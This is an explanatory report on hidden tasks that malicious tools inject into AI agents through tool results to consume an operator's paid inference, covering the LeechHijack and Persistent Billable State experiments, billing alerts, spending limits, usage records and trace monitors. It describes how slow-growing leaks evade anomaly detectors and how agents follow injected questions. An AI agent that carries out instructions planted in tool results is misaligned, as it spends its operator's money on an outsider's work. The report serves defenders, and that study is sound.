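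A sudden $40,000 day is 390 standard deviations above the average, so any detector would catch it, but the operator's loss depends on how soon the alert arrives. If it comes a day late and the abuse continues at the same rate, the operator loses nearly $40,000 more. With a 30-minute delay, the day's spending would pass the $1,300 alert threshold after about 47 minutes and reach about $2,100 by the time the alert arrived.

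Suppose a tool adds $50 of hidden work every day, or $18,250 a year. A typical day would then cost $1,050, well below the $1,300 threshold. Ordinary variation would push about one day in 160 above the threshold, instead of one in 740, so the operator would get roughly two alerts a year. But the alerts would come on busy days, when honest work accounts for most of the extra spending, so an investigation could easily end without finding the hidden work.

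Averaging over a longer period makes the leak easier to detect. Over 36 days, the average daily cost has a standard error of about $17, so an increase of $50 a day would be about three standard errors. By then the leak would have cost $1,800. This assumes that the operator knows the average from before the tool arrived, that daily costs vary independently, and that honest use hasn't changed, since 5% growth in honest use would raise the bill by the same amount.

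Most detectors also keep updating their forecasts, which can hide the leak. If the forecast is the average of the previous 30 days, it rises by $1.67 a day once the leak starts and reaches $1,050 after a month, when the hidden work counts as normal spending. If the tool was already there when the detector began collecting data, the forecast includes the leak from the start.

A detector based on day-to-day changes adapts even faster. Turbo360's *Automatic anomaly detection* describes a method that calculates the change in cost from each day to the next and compares these changes over 30 days. A steady $50 leak adds to the change only on the first day.

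Slow growth can hide much larger sums. Suppose the hidden work costs $2 on the first day and $2 more each day. The 30-day average never lags this growth by more than $31, or about a third of a standard deviation. After a year, the operator is paying $730 a day for hidden work and has lost $133,590 in total, while the alert threshold has risen to about $2,000.

| Hidden use | With the original $1,300 threshold | With a 30-day average | Cost |
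|---|---|---|---|
| $39,000 in one day | Alert | Alert | $39,000, plus losses during the delay |
| $50 every day | About two alerts a year | Part of normal spending after a month | $18,250 a year |
| $2 more each day | Even chance of an alert by about day 60 | Usually no alert | $133,590 in the first year |

Keeping the original threshold would limit the loss from slowly growing covert use to about $3,700 by day 60. But it would also trigger alerts whenever the operator's own business grew, so the operator would soon have to raise the threshold.

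Updating can also weaken a detector after a real attack. If the $40,000 day stays in the 30-day data, it raises the average to $2,300 and the standard deviation to about $7,000. The threshold would then exceed $23,000 for the next month, and a second attack costing $20,000 would pass without an alert. The software can avoid this by leaving flagged days out of the data.

### Alerts and hard limits

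A billing alert sends a message but, unlike a hard limit, doesn't block further use. Heaton (2026), in *A billing alert is not a spending limit*, gives the example of an alert that arrives at midnight on a Saturday, after which the charges keep growing until somebody reads it on Monday.

Most large providers now offer hard limits, although their scope varies.

| Provider | What happens at the limit | Where it applies |
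|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Requests fail | Organisation, project or API key, monthly |
| Anthropic | Requests fail | Organisation or workspace; daily, weekly or monthly |
| Google Cloud | New use of the service stops | One of four services in one project, monthly |
| Amazon | The whole project stops | Project, monthly, for a limited number of customers so far |
| Mistral | Requests fail | Workspace, monthly |

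For Azure OpenAI, Microsoft (2026) describes a stop that customers can build themselves from budget alerts and automation scripts.

Operators should check that a spending limit still works as it did when they set it. When OpenAI introduced monthly project limits in 2024, requests failed once a project reached its limit (Willison, 2024). OpenAI later changed the limits so that they only triggered alerts, according to a post in its developer forum, *How to Set Billing Limits and Restrict Model Usage for a Project*. Hard limits returned on July 22, 2026, according to Torii, a software-management company. OpenAI's *Spend limits* explains that customers now have to turn on enforcement separately.

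Hard limits don't act instantly either. According to PPC Land, Google's AI Studio, where developers manage access to Gemini, takes about ten minutes to enforce its spending caps, and the customer pays for anything spent in the meantime. In the Firebase case, spending averaged €69 a minute, so a ten-minute delay would have cost about €690 beyond the cap, far less than €54,000.

The period a spending limit covers matters more than the delay. Suppose the operator who normally spends $1,000 a day sets a monthly limit of $36,000. If abuse at $40,000 a day starts on the first of the month, it can use up the limit in less than 22 hours, and the operator's agents then stop working for the rest of the month. A daily limit of $1,500 would stop the same abuse after 54 minutes. Anthropic offers daily limits, while the caps described in Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* are only monthly.

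If someone manually lifts a Google Cloud cap, it won't take effect again that month unless the customer raises the amount, so an operator who rushes to restore service without finding the cause could lose the protection. According to Anthropic's *Rate limits*, the limit on an organisation's default workspace may not count or stop some uses, including Anthropic's hosted agents, but the organisation-wide limit does both.

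AWS estimates each customer's likely spending, based partly on the previous month, and doesn't let the customer set a limit below that estimate. Covert use during that month can therefore raise the lowest limit available. AWS also deletes a paused project's data if the customer does nothing for 90 days.

The $36,000 hard limit doesn't stop the $50-a-day leak, because the extra $1,500 a month leaves the bill well below it. Lowering the limit to $31,000 might catch the leak near the end of the month, but it would also shut down the agents in a month with slightly more legitimate work.

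### What changed, but not who benefited

When a detector sends an alert, it also tries to identify the cause. Amazon ranks the contributions of different services, accounts, regions and types of usage. Google's fast alerts name the project and the three separately priced items that contributed most. For the hidden story in Unit 42's experiment, the alert would give a cause something like "more output tokens from this model in this project", the same cause it would give if users had started asking for longer summaries.

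Dividing the bill into smaller parts makes a leak easier to detect. Suppose the $1,000 a day comes from ten similar agents, each costing $100 with a standard deviation of about $32. If one agent is responsible for the whole $50 leak, its spending rises by 1.6 standard deviations, compared with 0.5 for the total. The operator could then detect the increase by averaging over four days instead of 36. Microsoft says Foundry, its service for building agents, already shows estimated costs for individual agents. A per-agent breakdown would identify the agent whose costs had risen, but not which of its tools was responsible.

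Explaining a charge correctly may require evidence from outside the bill. In *I spent $200 a month to SEO-poison Google search results*, Yue (2026) describes noticing a $600 charge from Google AI Studio on a credit card statement and wondering whether one of several demonstration websites had become popular or someone had stolen a key. Google's charts showed that Gemini had cost about $20 a day in July and that requests had risen with the cost, which was consistent with both explanations.

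The web host's logs showed that all the traffic came from one address, which belonged to Google's search crawler. One of the sites used Gemini to generate a new page with new links for every visit, so the crawler never ran out of links to follow.

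## Why do usage records not show whose work was paid for?

A model provider's usage report shows how many tokens an operator used, but not who wanted the work. The model receives the user's question, the operator's instructions and the results of every tool in one request, and the provider charges all of it to the operator's account. Operators can keep more detailed records, but these rarely show how many tokens the model used because of each tool.

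### What providers and operators record

According to OpenAI's *Usage*, a customer can see the number of requests and the input, cached and output tokens for each period, broken down by API key, project, user, model or service tier. The cost report breaks down spending only by API key, project and type of charge.

Anthropic's reports similarly let customers divide token counts by key, model and workspace (Anthropic's equivalent of a project), in periods as short as a minute, according to its *Usage and Cost API*. The counts usually appear within five minutes, much sooner than most charges reach a cloud bill. The reports give costs only as daily totals, by workspace or type of charge.

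A newer report for Enterprise plan customers gives costs by the minute and adds labels such as product, user group and Slack channel (Anthropic's *Get Cost Over Time*). It lists at most 100 groups per period and has no row for the remainder. A company that uses Claude in 300 Slack channels could miss hidden work in a little-used one unless it requested that channel specifically. Comparing the sum of the rows with the overall total would show how much cost was missing, but not which channels it came from.

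None of these reports has a label for a run or for a third-party tool, although both companies count the use of their own tools, such as web search. Anthropic also reports how many skills and connectors (links to outside services) each Enterprise user used, according to its *Get started with the Claude Enterprise Analytics API*. These are counts of uses, so a skill that costs a cent counts the same as one that costs a dollar.

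Operators who want more detail can record it themselves with OpenTelemetry, an open standard for logging what software does. It describes a run as a set of spans, each covering one operation, such as a model call or a tool call. Its *Gen AI* labels include the agent, conversation, workflow and tool, along with counts of input, cached, output and reasoning tokens.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* puts token counts on the spans for model calls and agents, but the span for a tool call has only the tool's name and a call ID, with no token count. A log can therefore show that the agent called the code summariser and that the next model call used 2,000 input tokens, but not how many of those tokens came from the summariser. An operator could work that out from the prompts, tool results and outputs, but OpenTelemetry recommends leaving these out unless the operator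 asks for them, because they are often large and sensitive.

| Label | OpenAI usage report | Anthropic usage report | OpenTelemetry |
|---|---|---|---|
| API key | Yes | Yes | No AI-specific label |
| Project or workspace | Yes | Yes | No AI-specific label |
| Model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent | No | No | Yes |
| Run | No | No | Yes, through the trace or conversation ID |
| Third-party tool | No | No | Yes, but without tokens |
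| Text that caused the call | No | No | Only if the operator turns on content recording |
| Beneficiary | No | No | No |

The standard is also unfinished. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the AI labels moved to a separate repository in June and still had no official release on August 21. Software that supports the standard may fill in only some of the labels. Honeycomb, which sells monitoring software, says that Claude Code's telemetry fills in the standard fields for conversation, model and tool name, but not for agent name or token counts, so operators have to add those.

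### How one tool result gets billed eight times

Each model call repeats the conversation so far, so the input grows with every tool result. Suppose the initial prompt has P tokens, each tool result has T tokens, and the run makes N model calls. The first call has P input tokens, the second P + T, the third P + 2T, and the last P + (N − 1)T. Adding these up gives

total input = N·P + (N(N − 1)/2)·T.

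With P = 4,000, T = 2,000 and N = 10, the initial prompt accounts for 40,000 tokens and the tool results for 90,000, a total of 130,000. The tools returned only 18,000 tokens, so the provider charged for each of those tokens five times on average.

Suppose the tool result after call 2 contains an extra 5,000 tokens. Calls 3 to 10 each include them as input, so they add 40,000 tokens to the total. The tool's log entry shows only 5,000, and the usage report shows only that the model received more input.

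The extra text costs more the earlier it arrives. If the same 5,000 tokens arrived after call 9, they would enter only the last call. In a run of N calls, text that arrives after call k enters the N − k later calls, so a tool that the agent uses early can cost far more than one that returns the same amount of text at the end.

Caching removes most of this difference. The table uses Opus 5.5 prices, with repeated text billed at 5% of the input price, and excludes any charge for storing that text.

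| Run | Input tokens | Without caching | With caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 130,000 | $0.52 | $0.11 |
| 5,000 extra tokens after call 2 | 170,000 | $0.68 | $0.14 |
| 5,000 extra tokens after call 9 | 135,000 | $0.54 | $0.13 |

With caching, the extra text after call 2 costs 2.7 cents instead of 16, only a third more than if the provider charged for it once. The token count still rises by 40,000, so the problem would look much bigger to an operator who tracks tokens than to one who tracks spending.

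A tool can also raise the bill by answering slowly. Providers keep cached text for a limited time, so a long enough delay can make the operator pay full price for the whole conversation again. If this happens before call 10 of the honest run, that call costs 8.8 cents instead of 1.2. The delay adds almost three times as much to the bill as the 5,000 extra tokens did, even though the tool's result is normal.

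The model's output also becomes input in later calls, which the formula leaves out. Suppose a hidden task makes the model write Unit 42's 1,000-word story in call 3, and the story stays in the conversation. The operator pays 2.7 cents for the story as output. Without caching, the operator pays another 3.7 cents as the software sends it back in calls 4 to 10, so more than half of the story's cost would appear as input.

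*Persistent Billable State* confirmed the repeated billing in a small experiment with GPT-5.5, in which the agent retrieved a three-page document. The researchers added 400 useless tokens to the first tool result. The next three calls had 404, 407 and 404 more input tokens than in a clean run. When the researchers added the extra text to every result, the difference grew from 404 tokens to 812 and then 1,214, as the formula predicts. The agent completed the task every time.

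### How much an attacker can add

The main experiment in *Persistent Billable State* covered 243 runs, some of them without an attack, with models from six families, including GPT-4o, Mistral Large and Llama 3.3. The attacker controlled what an approved remote tool returned, but not the user's task or the agent software. All six attacks encouraged the agent to continue, but they raised the cost in different ways, such as padding the results, starting small and growing later, sending the agent between several tools on one server, or asking the model to write at length.

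In the most extreme run, total input was 14,293 times the input of the first call. This ratio greatly overstates what the attack added, because total input exceeds the first call's input in every run with more than one call. In the honest ten-call example, which involves no attack, the ratio is 32.5 (130,000 / 4,000). With a first prompt of 100 tokens and the same tool results, it would be 910.

The study's honest runs are a better baseline. Their median multiple was between 24 and 55 for five of the six model families. For Mistral Large, which had the 14,293 run, the median rose about 180-fold, from 24 in honest runs to 4,337 under the same type of attack. Even this comparison isn't exact, because the honest runs used a different task.

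At list prices, the median attack run cost $0.72 and the most expensive cost $3.40, while the most expensive honest run cost $0.025. These figures exclude cache discounts and cover 69 attack runs and only nine honest ones, because many of the models had no list price.

A more careful comparison found a much smaller effect. The researchers ran attacked and honest versions of the same four-call task on two providers, and both versions succeeded every time. Two attacks raised the cost by 19% to 31%, after cache discounts. A third, which grows only later in a run, changed the cost by −12% to almost zero.

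| Comparison | Under attack | Honest |
|---|---|---|
| Total input divided by first call's input | Up to 14,293 | Up to 209 |
| List price of a run | Up to $3.40 | Up to $0.025 |
| Cost of the same four-call task | 0.88 to 1.31 times the honest cost | 1 |

Most of the damage therefore came from making the agent run for more calls. Across models and attacks, the total input multiple rose with the number of calls (correlation 0.79). With the simplest attack, Llama 3.3 stopped within two calls in all nine runs, so the cost was limited even without a defence. An operator could watch for runs with unusually many calls, but would need its own logs because the providers' reports count requests per key rather than per run.

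Deleting old tool results would stop the repeated billing, but agents often need them. In another experiment, the researchers compared keeping all the results, deleting the earlier ones, and replacing the earlier ones with short summaries produced by ordinary code rather than a model. On tasks where later results repeated the important facts, keeping everything cost 21% to 36% more than the alternatives. On tasks that needed the earlier results, agents completed two of 12 after deletion, compared with 10 or 11 after summarising. The test data had a known structure, and such code may be harder to write for an arbitrary tool.

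### Four limits before a result goes back in

The researchers also built four limits into the agent software, which checks them before it sends a tool result back to the model. The table shows the middle of three settings and what each limit would do to the honest ten-call run.

| Limit | Middle setting | Honest ten-call run |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt size | 20,000 tokens per call and 50,000 per run | Stopped by call 10 at the latest |
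| Growth | 10,000 more tokens than the previous call, or an increase of over 2,000 that is also more than three times the first prompt | Allowed |
| Tool use | Five calls in a row, three at once, 15 in total | Stopped at the sixth |
| Cost | $0.10 per run | Stopped after call 4, without caching |

In recordings of 41 attacks, the limits stopped every attack at all three settings, and the growth limit triggered first in 40 of them. On short tasks, the growth limit raised only two false alarms in 1,050 runs without an attack. In live tests, the limits stopped 23 of 25 attacks. The other two had already failed because their requests were too large for the provider.

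The limits did much worse on long honest tasks. The tool-use limit interrupted all 60 honest runs of 8 to 12 steps. Applying it only when the prompt was also growing removed those interruptions, but the cost limit still stopped seven runs. In a separate test of the cost limit alone, nine of 24 honest tasks hit the $0.10 limit after finishing nine of their ten steps. Raising that limit to $0.13 and then $0.16 as the agent made verified progress let 22 of the 24 finish, though the larger budget alone might explain the improvement.

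Hidden work can also fit within the growth limit. The 5,000 extra tokens in the earlier example make the prompt grow by 7,000 tokens in call 3, which is below both thresholds. Tighter thresholds would catch the hidden work, but would also stop an agent that opened a long document. The limits can reduce an operator's losses, but they can't distinguish theft from a large job.

The researchers read the full code of 95 randomly chosen public repositories for MCP servers and related connection software. They found at least one of the four types of protective limit in 17 (18%, 95% confidence interval 12% to 27%). One repository limited cost, and none had all four types. An earlier scan of only some of each repository's files had missed 16 of the 17.

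The 82% figure doesn't measure how many operators are unprotected, because the survey looked mainly at servers, and the agent software decides what goes back to the model. The maintainers of the main MCP software kit for Python made this point when they closed the researchers' report, saying that the host application is responsible for limiting what returns to the model. The survey would also miss limits that an operator sets with its model provider.

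### Calls that look like the operator's own

A sampling request runs on the operator's account, so the provider's report includes it with the agent's other calls. The agent software could use a separate API key for each server's sampling requests, since OpenAI and Anthropic divide usage by key. In the earlier example, an honest summary through sampling costs 1.8 cents and the hidden story adds 2.7 cents. If the story appears in one run in twenty, the average cost on that key rises by 7.5%, while the operator's whole bill rises by 3%. Separate keys don't help detect a task hidden in a tool result, because the agent does that work in its own calls.

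Sub-agents, which an agent starts to do part of a job, also make attribution harder. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* places each agent's name and ID next to its token counts, so an operator can see what each one used. The trace can also show which agent started a sub-agent, but without the text of the messages it can't show whether the agent did so because of the user's request or a tool's result. Operators also have to avoid counting the same tokens twice when adding up usage, since both the agent's span and its individual model calls can include token counts.

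Many operators send their model calls through a gateway, a shared server that logs and controls them. Wang, whose company sells one, notes that a gateway records only the traffic that passes through it. It would not record a tool that runs on the agent's own machine, even if that tool's output caused the next model call.

Retries can hide extra work because failures are normal. If a tool returns an error near the end of the ten-call run, the agent needs another model call to try again, which costs about 9 cents without caching, even though the error may be only a few words long. An operator who logs the reason for each retry can see which tools cause the most retries, but can't tell from the log whether a tool is unreliable or fakes errors.

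If several agents share a key, the provider's report can't show which of them has become more expensive. Some usage has no ordinary key. Anthropic leaves the key blank for calls from its testing page, and lists some sessions of its hosted agents under a service account that the customer didn't create. An operator who sees the unfamiliar account might wrongly suspect a break-in.

On a flat-rate subscription, hidden work may not change the bill. The user would instead reach the plan's usage limit sooner and would probably assume they had worked more. The provider would then bear part of the cost, but it has little chance of recognising the hidden work because it doesn't know what the user asked for.

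### Reasoning tokens that customers can't count

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Providers charge for it as output but often show the customer only a summary, or nothing. OpenTelemetry has a label for reasoning tokens, but OpenAI's usage report has no separate field for them. A hidden task that makes the model reason longer without lengthening its answer can therefore look like an ordinary rise in output.

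If the provider has published its tokeniser (the program that splits text into tokens), a customer can use it to check the token count for any text it has, but not for reasoning it never sees. If the provider charges for 3,000 output tokens and the answer has 400, the other 2,600 could be reasoning about the user's task, reasoning about a hidden task, or an overcharge.

Operators can test for a hidden task by running the same request repeatedly, both with the suspicious tool result and with a clean replacement. Suppose the suspicious result adds 300 reasoning tokens on average, and the count varies between identical requests with a standard deviation of 500. With 50 runs of each version, the difference would have a standard error of 100 tokens, so an increase of 300 would be detectable. At 3,000 output tokens per run, the 100 runs would cost about $6 plus the cost of input. The test only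 works if the replacement contains everything the user's task needs, because missing information could also change how much the model reasons.

The same test can't reveal a provider that overstates its counts, because the overstatement would affect both versions. An outside auditor could detect the overstatement only with access to the hidden reasoning or with proof of its length that the provider couldn't fake.

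Reported token counts can also be irregular for unknown reasons. In the GPT-5.5 experiment, the researchers left two of the eight runs out of the token comparison because their input counts had breaks the researchers couldn't explain. The researchers had reached the model through a relay, which may have caused the breaks. An operator who sees something similar should rule out any software between the agent and the provider before blaming a tool or the provider.

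### What better records would cost

The easiest improvement is to record the number of tokens in each tool result and which later model calls included it. Multiplying the token count by the number of those calls gives the total input that the result caused. In the ten-call example, this would connect all 40,000 extra tokens to the tool that sent them. The record would take perhaps a few kilobytes per run and contain none of the user's text. Agent software already handles the necessary data, though it may have to estimate the token counts.

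This wouldn't reveal what the extra text was for, or how much output it led to. The operator has to keep the text to find that out. Storing every full request in the example would take about 520 kilobytes per run, at four characters per token, or 5.2 gigabytes for 10,000 runs. Most of that text is repeated, so storing each piece once, with a list of the calls that used it, would take about 0.9 gigabytes plus the model's output.

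Privacy is a bigger problem than storage. A complete trace can contain customers' files, private messages and passwords, which makes it worth stealing. OpenTelemetry suggests keeping the text in a separate store with its own access controls and putting only a reference to it in the log.

An operator can also keep fewer traces. If a tool adds a hidden task to one run in twenty, about 500 of every 10,000 runs are hijacked, and a random 5% sample of the traces would include about 25 of them. That is enough to detect repeated hijacking if someone reads them, but a single hijacked run would have a 95% chance of being left out of the sample. Keeping every trace for 30 days before deleting it would preserve evidence of single incidents, if someone becomes suspicious in that time.

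| Gap | Record that would help | Storage | Privacy risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated billing | Size of each tool result and the calls that included it | Very small | Low |
| Sampling requests | Separate key for each server, plus the prompt and reply | Small for the key, larger for the text | Low for the key, high for the text |
| Sub-agents | Agent ID, parent agent and the text that led to the sub-agent | Small without the text | Low without the text |
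| Retries | Reason and a link to the failed call | Very small | Low |
| Shared keys | One key per agent | None | Low, but more keys to protect |
| Flat-rate subscriptions | Tokens per run, even when they cost nothing extra | Very small | Low |
| Hidden reasoning | Separate count of reasoning tokens, and the reasoning if the provider releases it | Small for the count | High for the reasoning |
| Text that caused the work | Full trace | About 90 kilobytes per run in the example, plus output | High |

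No extra label would reliably identify the beneficiary. A server could include a stated purpose with each request, but a dishonest author would give an acceptable one. The operator has to judge from the text whether the work fits what the user asked for.

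## Can a hidden task be told apart from an agent's normal variation?

An operator usually can't detect one small hidden task from the token count of a single run, because an agent given the same request twice may use twice as many tokens the second time. The extra tokens become detectable when the operator compares enough runs. A complete trace also records the hidden task, but the models that researchers have used to search traces flag many runs that contain no hidden task.

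### The LeechHijack experiment

The most direct test is still LeechHijack, which Zhang and colleagues published in December 2025. In the version they tested, the tool does what the agent asked and stores the result. On some calls, it then returns a question from its author's server instead of the result. The agent treats the question as part of its task and calls the tool again, including its answer in the call. The tool sends the text of this call to its author and returns the stored result, and the agent continues the user's task. A trace of the run would therefore show an unrelated question followed by an extra call to the same tool.

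The team tested four models that are now old: DeepSeek-V3.1, Qwen3-30B, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. It ran each model in up to three agent frameworks (OpenManus, Pydantic-AI and OWL). The users' tasks came from GAIA, a set of multi-step questions that often require a web search, and GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions. The hidden tasks were exam questions from MMLU, which covers 57 subjects.

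The paper's headline success rate of 77.25% is the average share of hidden questions that one model, DeepSeek, answered correctly across six combinations of framework and test set. DeepSeek's developers report 87.1% on the same exam questions under normal conditions, so the outsider got somewhat worse answers than a paying customer would. Gemini did much worse, answering 43.62% correctly in the one setting reported, compared with 83.4% normally.

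Most users would have noticed little. With DeepSeek in OpenManus, the share of users' tasks that the agent completed rose in four of seven groups and fell in three. The paper does not discuss the exception, Pydantic-AI, where the share fell in six of seven groups, in one case from 73% to 53%. The groups were small, but a falling success rate might have been a better warning than the bill.

### What the hidden questions cost

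On average, one hidden question used 18.62% as many tokens as a whole normal run. Most of these were input tokens, because the agent software resent the conversation to the model along with the question. The outsider could probably have asked a model the same question directly using a few hundred tokens, so most of the tokens the operator loses to this method don't benefit the outsider.

The total for the run was much less regular. The table gives the average tokens per run in OpenManus. A run could contain more than one hidden question.

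| Model | User's tasks | Normal run | Run with hidden questions | Change | One hidden question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | GAIA | 113,906 | 123,627 | +9% | 8,888 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPQA | 59,825 | 61,186 | +2% | 6,229 |
| Qwen3-30B | GAIA | 50,280 | 45,335 | −10% | 5,149 |
| Qwen3-30B | GPQA | 31,458 | 47,425 | +51% | 9,118 |
| GPT-4o | GAIA | 45,420 | 56,308 | +24% | 5,919 |
| GPT-4o | GPQA | 29,650 | 41,681 | +41% | 7,308 |
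| Gemini 2.0 Flash | GAIA | 78,106 | 71,965 | −8% | 5,994 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPQA | 31,381 | 38,343 | +22% | 7,161 |

In two of the eight rows, the agent did extra work but used fewer tokens. Zhang and colleagues concluded from the logs that the interruption sometimes led the model to approach the user's task differently, which could make the task shorter. Chance probably contributed too, since the success rates reported for DeepSeek imply only 24 to 54 tasks per group.

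Time was even less informative. Hidden questions added 3.33% on average, or about three seconds each. In most groups the standard deviation was more than half the average time, and with OWL the average GAIA run time fell from 305 seconds to 265.

### Inside the interquartile range

To find out whether an operator could notice the extra tokens, the team ran each user's task five times without hidden questions and calculated the interquartile range of token use, which covers the middle half of the runs. In all four tool categories, a typical run with one hidden question stayed inside this range. With browser tools, the agent could answer up to eight hidden questions before its token total left the range.

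Suppose that token use in normal runs follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 60,000 tokens, and that a hidden task adds 8,000 (both figures are illustrative). An alarm set at the 75th percentile of normal runs, about 40,000 tokens above the average, would flag 25% of innocent runs and 29% of hijacked ones. Raising the threshold to three standard deviations above the average would cut false alarms to 0.13% of innocent runs, but it would catch only 0.21% of hijacked ones.

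Five runs are very few for measuring variation. If five runs gave a standard deviation of 60,000 tokens, the true value could be anywhere from about 36,000 to 172,000 (the 95% confidence interval). Eight hidden tasks fit inside the range for browser tools, but that number could easily have been four or 20 with another five runs.

Larger studies confirm that normal variation is wide. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) had eight models attempt 500 programming problems four times each. On average, the most expensive of the four attempts cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases up to 30 times as much. In the expensive attempts, the agents more often opened and edited the same files repeatedly, so repetition is weak evidence of outside interference. Asking the model for an estimate beforehand doesn't help much either. The models' estimates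 were consistently too low, and their correlation with the real totals was 0.39 at best.

### Forecasting one call at a time

Token use is far more predictable for a single model call than for a whole run. For *TokenCast*, Ouyang, Yue and colleagues (2026) recorded 11,712 runs with six models and trained a program to forecast token use. The program gives a range that should contain the true figure 90% of the time. For repeated runs of the same tasks, the range forecast before the run started averaged 752,500 tokens wide and contained only 82% of the outcomes. For a single call, the range was 315 tokens wide and contained 90%.

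The difference arises because the software can measure the input's length when a call begins, so only the output's length is uncertain. Unit 42's hidden story took about 1,300 output tokens, which would stand out against a range of 315 tokens.

A short answer to an exam question might not stand out. The forecast also takes the input as given, so the method wouldn't flag the text of the hidden question. Nor would it flag the extra call if the output had an ordinary length. The method could therefore catch an outsider who wants long texts but would probably miss LeechHijack.

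A detector would need a higher threshold than the 90% range. One call in ten falls outside that range by chance, and the median programming run with GPT-5.4 had about 20 calls, so a typical run with no hidden task would contain about two calls outside it. Ouyang and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 at a low reasoning setting, and longer reasoning would probably widen the range.

### Comparing many runs

Random variation averages out over many runs, while the cost of a hidden task doesn't. An operator could give some runs the suspicious tool and others a clean substitute, chosen at random, and compare the average token counts. The number of runs needed in each group is about

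n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / d²,

where s is the standard deviation between runs and d is the average number of extra tokens per run. The constants 1.96 and 0.84 give a 5% chance of a false alarm if the tool adds nothing and an 80% chance of detecting the extra tokens if it does. With s = 60,000 and d = 8,000, the operator needs about 880 runs with the tool and 880 without.

Replaying the same requests both ways is much more efficient, because differences in difficulty cancel out. If the difference within a pair has a standard deviation of 20,000 tokens, about 50 pairs are enough.

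These numbers assume a hidden task in every run. If only one run in ten contains a hidden task, the average increase falls to 800 tokens and the number of runs needed rises a hundredfold, because the formula divides by d squared. The costs below assume 100,000 input tokens per run at the Opus 5.5 price, without caching. All figures are illustrative.

| Method | Hidden task in every run | Hidden task in one run in ten |
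|---|---|---|
| Separate groups | 880 runs each, about $700 | 88,000 runs each, about $70,000 |
| Paired replays | 50 pairs, about $40 | 5,000 pairs, about $4,000 |

As in the test for hidden reasoning, the substitute has to do the same job equally well. Comparing the months before and after an installation would also pick up any changes in legitimate use. A positive result shows only that the tool adds tokens, which a legitimate tool with verbose results would also do.

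For rare hidden tasks, reading the traces is far more efficient than counting tokens. If one run in ten has a hidden task, a sample of 29 traces has a 95% chance of including at least one. The operator then needs a person or tool that can recognise the task in a trace.

### Asking a model to read the trace

Zhang and colleagues gave the complete log of each run to another model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, and asked for a one-word verdict. They tried a narrow prompt about a backdoor attack through a tool call and a broad prompt about whether the agent had strayed from the user's task and used extra resources.

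| Model and framework | Narrow prompt: hijacked runs caught | Narrow prompt: innocent runs passed | Broad prompt: hijacked runs caught | Broad prompt: innocent runs passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, OpenManus | 96.08% | 95.10% | 100% | 6.86% |
| Qwen, OWL | 38.61% | 91.18% | 100% | 31.37% |
| Gemini, OpenManus | 68.63% | 100% | 99.10% | 27.45% |
| Gemini, OWL | 39.60% | 94.12% | 100% | 10.78% |
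| Average | 60.73% | 95.10% | 99.78% | 19.12% |

The broad prompt describes the problem better, but it led the judge to flag four in five innocent runs. Agents often take detours that don't help answer the question, and the judge counted many of these as straying. With the narrow prompt, the result depended mostly on the framework. OWL has several agents working together, and its longer, more tangled logs made the hidden question harder to pick out.

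If one run in 1,000 is hijacked, a judge with the narrow prompt's average rates would catch 61 of the 100 hijacked runs among 100,000 and also flag about 4,900 innocent ones. Its precision would be about 1.2%, so a person would have to read about 82 flagged traces to find one hidden task. With the broad prompt, precision would be 0.12%, barely above the 0.1% expected from picking traces at random.

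None of the innocent Gemini runs in OpenManus raised a false alarm, but the reported percentages imply about 102 innocent runs in each setting, so the result is still compatible with a false-positive rate of 3%. At that rate, precision would be just over 2%.

A judge this unreliable becomes much more useful when the operator counts its flags by tool. Suppose a tool hijacks one in ten of the runs that use it. With the narrow prompt, the judge would flag 10.5% of those runs and 4.9% of runs without the tool. At the same error rates as before, detecting that difference takes about 360 runs in each group, compared with 88,000 in each for token counts. This assumes that the judge is equally likely to flag innocent runs in both groups. Some honest tools may produce results that trigger false flags, so a high flag rate is a reason to read some of that tool's traces rather than ban the tool.

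### Newer trace monitors

Researchers published several better monitors in 2026. None appears to have been tested on harmless hidden questions in current agents, so their results may not carry over to covert use of inference.

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) compared 17 monitor configurations on about 6,200 traces. On traces where a tool's result contained a malicious instruction, monitors that judged the agent's actions reached an AUC of 0.99, while monitors that judged the content of the conversation reached only 0.52. AUC is the chance that a monitor scores a randomly chosen harmful trace higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

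The figure is low because the harmless traces contained the same malicious instructions, which the agent had refused to follow. A monitor that looks for suspicious text would flag the harmless traces as well as the harmful ones. An operator searching for bad tools would want both flagged, because a tool that delivers such instructions is a problem even if the agent ignores them.

The high figure may also be too optimistic for hidden tasks, because the benchmark's injected instructions were harmful in themselves. A hidden task such as answering an exam question is harmful only because the wrong person is paying for it.

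These monitors score each action from 1 to 10, which would still help because the operator can raise the threshold until the number of false alarms is manageable. The judge in the LeechHijack study could output only true or false.

Monitoring an agent's traces can also cost more than the theft it is meant to detect. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (Zhang, Yang and Xu, 2026) compares two ways of using Claude Sonnet 5.5 to check an agent's actions before the agent carries them out: checking every action, and checking only those that match rules the same model had refined on earlier mistakes.

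| | Every action | Selected actions |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful runs caught | 81.5% | 72.8% |
| Innocent runs flagged | 11.8% | 5.9% |
| Tokens for checking, per run | 47,800 | 14,600 |
| Precision if one run in 1,000 is harmful | 0.7% | 1.2% |

Even the cheaper method uses more tokens per run than a LeechHijack question did. If one run in 1,000 contained a hidden task of 8,000 tokens, the operator would use 14.6 million tokens on checks for each hidden task. A cheaper model could do some of the checking, and the same checks can prevent much worse things than stolen inference. But an operator worried only about the bill would do better to check a random sample of runs.

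The false-positive rate is also uncertain, because it comes from 68 innocent runs and the same configuration flagged 24.2% of 33 innocent runs in an earlier validation test. The rules might also skip a hidden question, since they select actions that look risky and an extra calculator call doesn't look risky.

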